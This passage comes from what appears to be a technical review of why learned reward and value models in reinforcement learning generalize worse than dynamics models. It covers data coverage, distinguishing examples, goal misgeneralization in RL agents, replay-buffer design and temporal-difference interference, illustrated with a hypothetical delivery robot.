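The tokenizer and the dynamics model each trained for 30,000 more steps with the new sampling. Rollout quality, measured in decibels of image similarity above a baseline that repeats the last frame, improved by 0.88 decibels. A similar model without the new sampling scored about 3 decibels. The action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain that rise, because the ratio rose by only 0.02 when the dynamics model trained for just as many extra steps but only the tokenizer got the new sampling.

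Hansen and Wang also developed three signals that predict hallucination without access to the true outcome. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when the tokenizer decodes and re-encodes it, the second measures how unstable the prediction is while the model generates it, and the third measures how much predictions vary between random seeds. Each signal's correlation with rollout quality was about 0.8 in absolute value.

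They compared these signals with simpler ones by computing the probability that each ranks a hallucinating case above a sound one, where 0.5 is chance. For diverging scenes, their three signals scored 0.92 to 0.94. The number of training frames for the task scored only 0.53, which suggests that the amount of data is a poor measure of coverage. However, the amount of motion in the scene scored 0.93. Fast scenes may be hard to predict regardless of coverage, so the three signals' high scores are only indirect evidence that poor coverage causes the hallucinations.

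### Fifty episodes from different policies

A better test of coverage keeps the amount of data fixed and changes the policy that collects it. Hansen and Wang did this by fine-tuning their model on 50 episodes per task from each of five sources. The "curiosity" policy chose actions that were likely to lead to hallucinations, according to the decode-and-re-encode signal. The table shows rollout quality on the 10 new tasks, in decibels above the repeated-frame baseline.

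| Source of the episodes | Tested on expert behaviour | Tested on human play |
|---|---|---|
| No movement | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Random actions | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Expert policy | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Curiosity | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Human play | 2.2 | 5.6 |

The ranking of data-collection policies depended on which behaviour the model was tested on. Human play was by far the best preparation for predicting human play, but expert and curiosity data were better for predicting expert behaviour. Even random actions prepared the model better for human play than expert demonstrations did. Saying that a dataset has good coverage therefore means little without saying which situations the model will have to predict.

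Most of the failure on new tasks was perceptual. Before fine-tuning, rollouts were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Fine-tuning only the dynamics model on random actions barely helped, leaving rollouts 11.3 decibels worse on the combined test. Fine-tuning the tokenizer as well made them 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

MMBench2 has a reward label on every transition, so it would be well suited to measuring the component gap. Hansen and Wang trained a reward head, but they report only its effect on the dynamics model. Rollout quality changed very little, from 3.01 to 3.14 decibels. They don't report how accurately the head predicted rewards on familiar or unfamiliar tasks, and their planning scores don't measure this accuracy.

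### Two more comparisons at a fixed budget

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) compared two versions of the same robot policy, one from earlier in training and one from the end. The later version had a similar average success rate but failed on every attempt from more of the starting positions. Sun and colleagues call this a loss of coverage.

Two dynamics models used the same frozen image encoder and were trained on the same 200 demonstrations. Each was also trained on 1,000 episodes, including failures, from either the earlier or the later version of the policy. The model with the earlier policy's data predicted held-out episodes better at one, two and three steps ahead on both a threading task and a task of putting away a mug, but the differences were small. At two steps, its error was 2.5% lower on threading and 1.2% lower on the mug task. In a test on a real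 robot, with 200 added episodes per model, it had an advantage of 1.1 decibels in image similarity.

Broader data helped value estimates too. Sun and colleagues trained critics on episodes from each of the two policies and checked how often the critics ranked pairs of actions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Critics trained on the earlier policy's data scored 53.4% on threading and 58.9% on the mug task, compared with 52.1% and 54.7% for those trained on the later policy's data. Better coverage can therefore improve both the dynamics model and the value estimates, and it isn't obvious in advance which will gain more.

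*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison for language models that predict the next state of a text-based environment. For SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the researchers trained one model on 4,000 episodes played by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four different agents. They let other agents act inside the learned model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment.

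For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent whose behaviour differs more from GPT-4o's, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 with mixed data. Across the four agents that supplied no training data, the average rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but GPT-4o-mini accounts for all of that increase. GPT-4-turbo's ratio also rose, GPT-4.1's stayed the same, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.92 to 0.82. GPT-4o-mini succeeds in only 13% of its real episodes, so its ratio is based on few successes. The result is consistent with varied behaviour being important, but it is weak evidence that mixing agents helps in general.

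### Why some dynamics recombine well

The same work also contains evidence in favour of dynamics models. In ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, Li and colleagues tested their models on new layouts and new types of room. Agents succeeded about as often in the learned model as in the real environment. The models received a full description of the initial state and had learned a lot about households from earlier language training, which makes the result less surprising, but it still shows that a dynamics model can work on combinations missing from its interaction data. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if both the next state and the reward are right, so the result can't be used to compare dynamics generalization with reward generalization.

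Nam and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why some dynamics transfer. Often each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one. Whether the delivery robot moves north depends on the action and on what is directly ahead, and not on the colour of the counter or the parcel it is carrying. Let $u_k$ be the inputs that affect factor $k$. If the training data cover every value of $u_k$ that occurs in the test, the model never has to extrapolate, even if the complete situation is new. Suppose the model has also learned each of these rules with an error of at most $\varepsilon_k$ on the covered inputs. The error of the whole prediction is then at most

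$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2}$$

This result assumes that the model has found the right rules, which isn't true of a model that has learned to ignore the action. The rules may also differ between free movement, contact and grasping, in which case the data have to cover the relevant inputs for each separately. That would explain the pattern in AnyGoal. In free space, a movement has much the same effect everywhere, so examples from one place help in another. In contact, the effect depends on the exact positions and angles of two objects, so there are many more combinations to cover.

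Dynamics models can therefore also generalize poorly when coverage is poor. An older experiment suggests the same. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) gave agents the additional task of predicting the next state and reward. When the agents trained on only a few starting conditions, the added task widened the gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar ones, even though its targets were dense.

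None of these experiments compares a dynamics model with a reward model at equal coverage, which would require controlling how well the data cover the situations that determine reward. But they suggest how to correct the robot's raw gap. Suppose the record covers 90% of the transitions in the dynamics test well and the other 10% thinly. If the model gets 94% of the well-covered transitions right and 54% of the thinly covered ones, its overall score is still 90%. If nearly all the cases in the reward test are thinly covered, the reward model's 55% should be compared with 54%, not with 90%. Since both models score 95% in familiar rooms, the drops are then 41 points for dynamics and 40 for reward, and the original 35-point gap disappears even though neither model has changed.

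## Giving reward models data that cover the test situations

An experimenter can give the delivery robot's reward model better data instead of testing the dynamics model on harder cases. Recording more of the robot's ordinary work wouldn't provide such data, because another thousand trips past the blue and grey counters would help the dynamics model predict where the robot goes next but would add almost no evidence about whether a delivery to those counters earns a reward.

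### Distinguishing examples

Suppose the reward model has learned the red-counter rule, a usually correct stand-in for the true rule that a delivery to any counter earns a reward. Write $R$ for the true reward and $\tilde R$ for the stand-in. A transition is a distinguishing example if

$$R(s,a,s') \neq \tilde R(s,a,s')$$

Only the 10 deliveries in other rooms qualify. Driving past a blue counter earns nothing under either rule.

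If a share $\alpha$ of the transitions are distinguishing and the two rewards differ by $d$ on each of them, a model that follows the stand-in has a mean squared error of $\alpha d^2$. For the robot this is 0.0001. A model that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.002, so the red-counter rule removes 95% of that error, and learning the true rule can remove only the remaining 5%.

The distinguishing examples depend on the stand-in. If the reward model has learned to reward any arrival at the red counter, with or without a parcel, then every visit there that doesn't end in a delivery is distinguishing too. These visits all have a reward of 0, so counting deliveries would miss them. A third rule, "hand over a parcel anywhere", fits all 200 deliveries. Only a parcel left somewhere other than a counter would refute it. If the robot has never left one in such a place, the record contains no distinguishing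 examples for this rule.

Dynamics models can also learn stand-ins, such as "driving north works only in the room with the red counter". But any successful step north in another room contradicts that rule. If a tenth of the robot's 100,000 steps are northward steps in other rooms, the dynamics model has 10,000 examples that distinguish the stand-in from the true rule, while the reward model has 10 such examples for its own stand-in. The same dataset can therefore cover the dynamics well and the reward badly.

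### Changing one reward

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when an agent's new data cover only one part of its environment. The environment has two goal locations, T1 and T2. In the first phase, reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, and the agent trains from starting positions all over the environment. In the second phase, the reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but never sees T2. The researchers then test it from starting positions elsewhere. If it has updated its estimate for T1 and remembered the rest of the environment, it should go to T2.

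They ran this test on DreamerV2 with a simulated two-jointed arm that the agent sees through camera images. In one version, they kept all the data from the first phase in the replay buffer. In the other, they cleared the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The agent did not adapt to the new reward in either version.

To find out why, Wan and colleagues mapped the reward that DreamerV2 predicted for each position of the arm. When they kept the old data, the predicted reward at T1 was still too high at the end of the second phase, because the buffer contained many transitions with the old reward of 4. When they cleared the buffer, the prediction was correct at T1 but completely wrong in the rest of the environment. The network had no data from outside the zone and lost what it had learned about that area, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

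The version that kept its data did poorly even in a third phase, when the agent could again start anywhere. It stayed with the worse target despite much longer training.

The stale data were outdated only for the reward model. The arm moved the same way in both phases, so the old transitions were still correct targets for the dynamics model. Clearing the buffer took data away from both models, leaving them to train on the same narrow set of transitions. Wan and colleagues report reward predictions and returns but not dynamics errors, so we can't tell whether the dynamics model forgot as much as the reward model or calculate a component gap.

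They also tried oversampling in a simpler neural-network agent that drives a car up a hill. The best configuration drew half of its model-training data from rewarded transitions but still produced a poor policy. Oversampling alone can't solve this problem, because it repeats rewarded transitions whether or not their labels are out of date.

A tabular experiment shows that value estimates can be wrong even when the reward model is accurate. Two agents learned the same kind of one-step model of a grid. One updated the values of randomly chosen states, and the other updated only the value of its current state. They did about equally well in the first phase, but only the agent that updated random states adapted in the second. The other agent's values outside the T1 zone remained out of date because it never visited those states. Evaluating the value function alone would have made this look like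 a failure to learn the new reward.

### Forgetting only nearby data

A year later, in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues fixed both problems by changing which data the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest transition when it is full, but theirs discards the oldest transition near the new one once that neighbourhood contains a set number of transitions. New data from T1 then replace old data from T1, and the data from T2 stay.

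The method needs a measure of which states are near each other. The researchers trained a network to give similar codes to states one action apart and dissimilar codes to other states. They trained it on data from random actions at the start of training, then kept it fixed.

DreamerV2 trains on sequences, so deleting single transitions would leave gaps. When a state is due for removal, the agent keeps the transition but deletes its reward label and sets the reward loss there to zero, so the dynamics model can still learn from the transition. The masking experiment proposed for the robot would do the reverse, hiding dynamics targets and keeping the rewards.

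With this buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and came close to the best possible return. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5. A model trained with squared error would predict 2.5 if half of its examples from T1 had the old reward of 4 and half had the new reward of 1. With a small ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but had forgotten T2.

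The new buffer needed little data. In a grid world with 256 distinct states, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept 100 transitions per state, or 25,600 in total, and their agent adapted. An agent with an ordinary buffer that held all 1.8 million transitions did well for a while in the second phase and then got worse. At first the buffer contained enough new rewards from T1 to outweigh the old ones and still had enough data from elsewhere. As training continued, data from the T1 zone crowded out the rest.

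This is good evidence that the data caused the reward errors, because the same kind of agent predicted rewards correctly once its buffer contained the right examples. However, it is limited evidence about generalization to unfamiliar situations, since DreamerV2 had seen both targets in training. In a harder version, the targets had different colours and appeared in new positions in every episode, and the agent adapted there too. But Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also don't report dynamics errors, and they tested only changes in reward in environments that are easy to explore.

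### Progress labels in five text environments

If sparse labels were the main reason that reward models generalize badly, labelling every step should help a lot. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* with a benchmark called RewardPrediction, which contains 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), stacking blocks (BlocksWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld). Every step has a reward between 0 and 1 for progress towards a stated goal.

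They trained one reward model on each environment and another on all five. The scores below are EPIC distances, which here depend on the correlation between predicted and true rewards. A perfect correlation gives 0 and no correlation gives about 0.71. The averages over the other four environments are calculated from the individual scores.

| Training data | Same environment | Other four, average | All five, average |
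|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.476 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.305 | 0.613 | 0.552 |
| WebShop | 0.242 | 0.686 | 0.597 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.472 | 0.545 | 0.530 |
| TextWorld | 0.203 | 0.616 | 0.533 |
| All five | – | – | 0.282 |

Shen and colleagues report that the error of single-environment models rose by 138% on average in unfamiliar environments. The figure depends on how one averages, since the mean error rises from 0.287 to 0.600, or 109%, while the average of the five models' percentage increases is 132%. By any of these measures the models generalized badly. A rule that ignores the text and assumes that progress rises steadily with time had an error of 0.540 overall, lower than the single-environment models' average in unfamiliar environments.

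The model trained on all five environments did much better, but it also had five times as much data, with 175,000 training pairs instead of 35,000. The extra data seems to have hardly improved predictions in any given environment, because the five specialized models had an average error of 0.287 on their own environments, almost the same as the combined model's 0.282. The combined model's advantage was that it had trained on every environment in the test, so its score shows the benefit of coverage and not an ability to handle new environments.

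The labels are somewhat artificial. In a successful sequence of $T$ expert steps, step $t$ gets a reward of $t/T$. For the task of putting a hot potato on the dining table, walking to the countertop gets 0.17, picking up the potato 0.33 and arriving at the microwave 0.50. Each step raises the reward by the same amount, however much it contributes to the task. Steps from a random policy get 0. A model could therefore learn to recognize how experts behave in one environment without learning what progress means.

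The models also learned from these numbers only indirectly, by training on pairs of sequences to give the better one a higher score. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the supervision was less dense than a label on every step suggests.

This benchmark has no matching test of dynamics. An experimenter could train a model on the same sequences to predict the next observation and test it in the other four environments. A model trained only on household tasks would presumably be very bad at predicting what a shopping website shows after a search. The increase in reward error is therefore weak evidence that rewards generalize worse than dynamics, since the dynamics error might have increased even more.

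Shen and colleagues' own method suggests that rewards can generalize well if a system doesn't have to learn them from scratch. A language model lists the relevant objects and their properties, both for the current situation and for the goal, and the reward measures how similar the two lists are. The method scored 0.297 without any training on the benchmark, nearly matching the reward model trained on all five environments. But the language model had already learned from a huge amount of text, which probably covered kitchens and shops quite well.

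### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) provides the most cited evidence that goals generalize worse than capabilities. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

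The standard setup trained the agent on 100,000 levels with many combinations of gaps, platforms and enemies, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied. No training example distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", so a policy that followed the second rule earned every coin. The result is therefore at best a raw gap in generalization, measured under very unequal coverage.

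When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 distinguishing examples. If the robot's 10 deliveries in other rooms come from 10 different episodes, they make up 1% of its 1,000 episodes. That is half of CoinRun's share but 200 times fewer examples, and a network can memorize 10 exceptions more easily than 2,000.

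In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Larger regions improved generalization, but the agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Examples with the cheese near the corner but not in it evidently did little to teach the agent to look for cheese on the far side of the maze.

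These agents had a policy and a value function but no reward model or dynamics model. The researchers judged the agents mainly by their behavior, so we can't tell whether a reward model trained on the same levels would have failed.

Across 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin, the CoinRun agent's value function assigned a much higher value to the end of the level than to earlier points. The coin made no clear difference. In training, the coin and the end of the level predicted the reward equally well, so the value function could predict it without distinguishing them.

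The policy had learned a different rule from the value function. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the value function gave its highest values just before the wall. If a policy can differ from its own value function, it can also differ from a reward model, so an agent's behaviour in a new situation is unreliable evidence about its reward predictions.

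### How many distinguishing levels are enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of distinguishing levels more systematically. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true goal. This definition compares optimal behaviour, so it is less strict than requiring the rewards to match on every transition. For example, a stand-in that doubles every reward differs from the true reward on every rewarded transition but leads to the same optimal behaviour in every level.

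They trained agents in three grid worlds. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table also includes CoinRun.

| Environment | True goal | Stand-in | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
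| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Go to the right end | 2%, with no smaller positive share tested |

At lower shares, the agents in the grid worlds still did well on ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they successfully pursued the stand-in. The threshold differs by a factor of ten between the two cheese environments, possibly because a fixed corner is easier to find than cheese, whereas a dish is about as hard to find, so the dish has less of an advantage as a stand-in.

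Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training may barely penalize the wrong goal when only a small share of levels are distinguishing. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return. A policy that always pursues the stand-in loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, and if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at this policy. If a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than $C$ on each, its average loss in deployment is more than $\beta C$.

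The proof shows only that such a policy could result. The same reasoning applies to a reward model if we replace lost return with prediction error. The robot's red-counter rule has a squared error of only 0.0001, so a training run that stops at or above this error could leave the rule in place.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. An ideal policy that can see which level it is in has no regret on any level. A policy with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on its worst level must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that ignores the cheese can't meet this condition, because its regret is high on levels where the cheese has moved.

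The training program generates levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent on those with the highest estimates. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method generalized correctly when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which also edits levels and is given the best possible return for each, was robust at every positive share tested. When none of the generated levels are distinguishing, the method can succeed only if the edits create some.

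The method depends on good regret estimates. A more realistic estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level, but in Keys and Chests the agent rarely does well by chance on distinguishing levels, so its estimated regret there is low, and the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the true reward is available in the distinguishing levels. That is reasonable for cheese in a simulated maze, but people may not know how to score the strange situations in which different goals would lead an advanced AI to act differently.

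Like the CoinRun experiments, none of these experiments measures reward or dynamics predictions. An experimenter could do so fairly easily by training both models at each share of distinguishing levels and plotting their errors on the same new levels. The dynamics model should have its own distinguishing levels in the same proportions, such as levels where a type of wall that is usually solid isn't.

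### Covering reward functions as well as states

Some tests change the reward function itself. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tests MuZero on both procedural generalization, where the layout changes but the logic of the rewards stays the same, and task generalization, where the environment stays the same but the reward function changes.

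The task generalization experiments used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its two broader benchmarks, the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks, such as pushing an object or picking it up, and is then tested on new ones. MuZero trained for 50 million frames with dense rewards. If those frames were divided evenly among 45 tasks, it had about 1.1 million per task, which is plenty for learning how the arm moves. But it had only 45 examples of how reward functions vary from task to task, and more frames of the same tasks would not increase that number.

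Anand and colleagues found that planning and additional self-supervised training (learning to predict aspects of the agent's own observations) clearly improved MuZero's generalization to new game levels. These methods helped less on new tasks in Meta-World, although MuZero did well on the 45 training tasks there. Meta-World's rewards were dense, so sparse rewards don't explain the difference.

However, this comparison puts the reward side at a disadvantage. All the tasks share the same physics, so the dynamics hardly change between training and testing, while the reward function is entirely new. A fair comparison would also train an agent under 45 different sets of physical rules and test it under new ones.

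Pushing a block earns a reward in one task and nothing in another, so a reward model can't predict the reward from the state and action alone. It also needs a description $g$ of the task, which makes its prediction $R(s,a,g)$. To generalize to new tasks, it needs data that cover $g$ as well as states and actions. All 1,000 of the delivery robot's episodes have the same task, so they give its reward model only one example of a reward function. If the company starts rewarding the robot for collecting empty boxes, these episodes contain no evidence about the new reward, however many counters they cover.

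### Exploring first and labelling afterwards

An experimenter can avoid the holes in coverage that come from pursuing a goal by separating data collection from the reward:

1. Let the robot explore without any reward, trying different actions in every part of the building.
2. Afterwards, calculate the true reward for every recorded transition.
3. Train the dynamics and reward models on the same transitions, with the same number of updates.
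4. Test both on the same new transitions, labelled in the same way.

Sekar and colleagues' agent Plan2Explore follows the first step. Anand and colleagues describe agents in this line of work as learning the dynamics in an exploratory phase before they are given a task, but needing the reward function at evaluation. This is a drawback for an agent that has to discover its rewards by itself, but it doesn't matter in a matching experiment, because the experimenter knows the reward function and can apply it to every transition.

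Exploration can make a large difference without producing any more deliveries. Suppose 10 of the building's 500 cells are next to a counter, only one of which is red, and one of the robot's five actions is to hand over a parcel. If the robot spends equal time in every cell, carries a parcel half the time and chooses its actions at random, the expected number of deliveries in 100,000 steps is

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{10}{500} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{5} = 200$$

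This is the same number as in the original record, but about 180 of these deliveries are now at other counters, up from 10. The robot also releases a parcel away from any counter about 9,800 times, and each of these examples contradicts the rule "hand over a parcel anywhere". The reward labels are as sparse as before, so comparing reward models trained on the two records would show how much of the gap came from coverage alone.

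The experimenter can also reuse the same exploration data for many reward functions, labeling the transitions once for deliveries, once for entering a lift and once for parking at a charger, then training a reward model on each set of labels. If deliveries generalize badly but the other two generalize well, the problem lies with deliveries and not with rewards in general. The unrewarded badge readers in the same data can serve as a placebo.

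### Why identical data can still give unequal coverage

Exploration doesn't guarantee enough rewards. If the robot first has to fetch a parcel from a depot, and random exploration leaves it carrying one only 1% of the time, the expected number of deliveries falls from 200 to 4. The dynamics model would still have 100,000 varied transitions. Training the robot to seek surprising dynamics could make this worse, since it may visit a slippery ramp repeatedly while ignoring a counter where every movement is predictable.

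Even in the favourable case, the dynamics model has better evidence about new rooms than the reward model. There are 5,000 combinations of cell, action and carrying or not carrying a parcel, and the record contains an average of 20 examples of each. Coverage would be equal for tabular models, but a network can learn the rule for driving from all 500 cells and the rule for deliveries from only 10 counters. For recognizing counters in a new room, the sample size is therefore closer to 10 counters than to 200 examples, just as MuZero had 45 tasks and not 50 million.

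The test can be unequal too, since new rooms may have familiar floors but unfamiliar counters. Coverage checks like those Nam and colleagues used would therefore have to consider each model's relevant inputs separately.

Deliveries would be better matched with a part of the dynamics that also depends on recognizing a kind of object, such as whether a door opens when the robot pushes it. The experimenter could record 20 pushes at each of 10 doors and 20 deliveries at each of 10 counters, with similar numbers of failed attempts, and then test both models on doors and counters that look equally different from those in the training data. If the reward model still had the larger generalization drop, neither the number of examples nor the variety of objects would explain the difference.

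She would also have to check both datasets for stand-ins she hasn't thought of. For example, all 10 counters might be near a window. She could train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, find new situations where their predictions disagree, and collect labels there. She should do the same for the dynamics model, with the same number of extra labels. This won't find a stand-in that all the reward models have learned, because their predictions will agree and be wrong.

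## Separating noise in value targets from failure to generalize

Suppose the delivery robot's three models have equally good coverage of the building. The value function may still do worse in new rooms, because its targets can be wrong even when the robot's log is perfect. A value function trained on poor targets may never have learned the correct values in the familiar rooms, so its errors in new rooms would be weak evidence of how well values generalize.

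### Variance, bias and movement

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a Monte Carlo target (the observed return) is correct on average but has high variance because it sums random rewards over the whole episode. A one-step bootstrapped target has low variance because it depends on only one random reward and one random transition, but it is biased because it includes any error in the next state's estimated value.

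Value targets also change during training. A bootstrapped target changes whenever training changes $V(s')$. The correct values themselves change when the policy changes, so old returns in the replay buffer may reflect how the robot used to drive. Using observed returns instead of bootstrapping removes the bootstrapping bias, but those returns can still be out of date.

Suppose the robot follows a fixed policy down a corridor to a counter that is closed half the time. A successful delivery earns 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct value $k$ steps before the delivery is

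$$V_k = 0.5 \times 0.99^k$$

which is 0.452 at 10 steps and 0.409 at 20 steps. Now suppose the network overestimates the value at 10 steps by 0.3, perhaps because that cell looks like one beside the red counter. The target at 11 steps is then too high by 0.297, and if nothing corrects the error on the way, the target at 20 steps ends up too high by $0.3 \times 0.99^{10}$, or 0.27.

If the values were stored in a table and the agent replaced them all with their expected targets at the same time, this error would move back one cell per update and eventually leave the corridor. But a network may keep making the same mistake at 10 steps because it can't tell the two cells apart. Every earlier cell then settles on a value that is too high.

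The observed return from 20 steps away avoids this bias, but its standard deviation is 0.409 because it is 0.818 when the counter is open and 0 when it is closed. Averaging three returns reduces the standard error to 0.24, which is below the bias of 0.27, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.04. Longer trips with more random events would need more episodes.

Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019) showed both sides of this trade-off in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates*. They tested value functions on a map where a wall completely separated a room with rewards from one without. Networks trained on observed returns overestimated values in a narrow strip behind the wall. With bootstrapping, the overestimates spread far into the unrewarded room.

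They also give an example where bootstrapping is better. If five rooms open onto one corridor and the robot starts 20 episodes in each, observed returns provide 20 samples per room. With bootstrapping, each room's estimate uses the corridor's value, which is based on all 100 episodes, so the variance is five times lower. In their experiments, observed returns did better on most of the simple maps when data were plentiful, while bootstrapping did better when data were scarce. On four Atari games, bootstrapping did well with every amount of data they tried.

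### How far an update spreads

Researchers call training on bootstrapped targets temporal-difference (TD) learning. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, studied whether it also makes networks generalize less. They measured interference, which for two examples $u$ and $v$ is the inner product of their loss gradients:

$$\rho_{u,v} = \nabla_\theta J(u) \cdot \nabla_\theta J(v)$$

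If the inner product of the loss gradients on $u$ and $v$ is positive, a small gradient step that reduces the loss on $u$ also reduces the loss on $v$. Because the loss in TD learning keeps changing, a second measure uses the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs, which is more stable.

The first experiment turned image classification into a game. The agent starts with an 8 × 8 window at the centre of an image. It can move the window to reveal more, or name one of ten classes. An episode ends with a correct answer or after 20 steps. The experiment compared TD agents with ordinary classifiers on new images, varying the size of the networks and the number of training images.

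Higher interference went with a larger gap between training and test performance among classifiers, but with a smaller gap among TD agents with enough data. So the TD agents that generalized badly tended to treat each situation separately, like a lookup table. But learning values is closer to regression than to classification, and the results for two ordinary regression tasks were inconsistent. When Bengio and colleagues pooled all training-set sizes, both regression and TD learning showed weak negative correlations between interference and the gap.

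Bengio and colleagues' second experiment compared TD learning with regression more directly. They trained networks on recordings of an expert agent playing three Atari games. Some networks learned by regression to fixed targets, either observed returns or the expert's value estimates. Others learned by TD, bootstrapping from their own estimates. After updating a network on one moment of the game, they measured how much the TD loss fell at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later.

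With fixed targets, an update clearly helped at neighbouring moments, especially within 10 steps. With bootstrapping, the benefit was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. Some networks learned from one-step targets that used the expert's fixed estimate for the next state, and their updates spread about as far as those of networks trained directly on the expert's values. So the learner's own changing estimates in the target caused the problem, not the one-step formula.

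A possible explanation is that TD errors often change sign between neighbouring states. Write $\delta_x$ for the prediction at $x$ minus its target. For two states $x$ and $y$, the interference is

$$\rho_{x,y} = \delta_x\,\delta_y\,\nabla_\theta V(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta V(y)$$

Neighbouring states look similar, so the gradients of their values usually point in similar directions. But if $V$ is above its target at one state and below its target at the next, correcting one error makes the other worse. A network can avoid this conflict by learning to treat the two states separately. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with high interference and errors that often changed sign between neighbouring states performed much worse than others.

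When Bengio and colleagues made the targets depend more on observed rewards and less on bootstrapping, the gradients at neighbouring moments became more similar. This supports their explanation, but these Atari tests measure how updates spread within recorded games and don't measure how accurate the values are in new games.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a reason to expect this in the mathematics of TD learning. They split the error of a tabular value function into components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures how smoothly it varies from one state to the next. A component that is the same everywhere has $\lambda_i = 1$, while one whose expected value flips sign at every step has $\lambda_i = -1$. Over training time $t$, the errors shrink as

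$$e^{-t} \ \text{(observed returns)}, \qquad e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)} \ \text{(TD learning)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD rate is 0.01 for the constant component and 1.99 for the flipping one. TD learning therefore corrects the flipping error, the most jagged kind, 199 times as fast as the constant one, whereas training on observed returns corrects both at the same rate. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained by TD learning must fit jagged targets early and so learns features that separate states instead of grouping them.

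To test this in deep networks, they updated a network on one transition at a time and recorded how its predictions changed on the others. In Atari games with dense rewards, updates affected predictions on the other transitions less and less, until the network behaved much like a lookup table. Without rewards, updates continued to affect those predictions. Giving the delivery robot denser rewards could therefore help its reward model but make its value function generalize less.

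They also trained fresh networks to imitate the finished agents, which kept the targets fixed. In Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the imitators did clearly better than the originals on new levels of several games. This suggests that a network's training history can limit its generalization even after its targets have become good. However, these networks imitated policies, so the result is only indirect evidence about value functions.

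The choice of loss matters too. *Stop Regressing* (2024) compares training value functions with the usual squared error and with classification, where each target is spread across neighbouring bins. Adding random noise to the recorded rewards hurt classification less. Classification also did better when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, but not when the game was deterministic. Most of the advantage disappeared when the networks estimated the values of a fixed policy, which suggests that classification helps partly by coping with targets that change during training. These experiments measured game scores, not the accuracy of the values, but they are a good reason to use the same loss for all the targets being compared.

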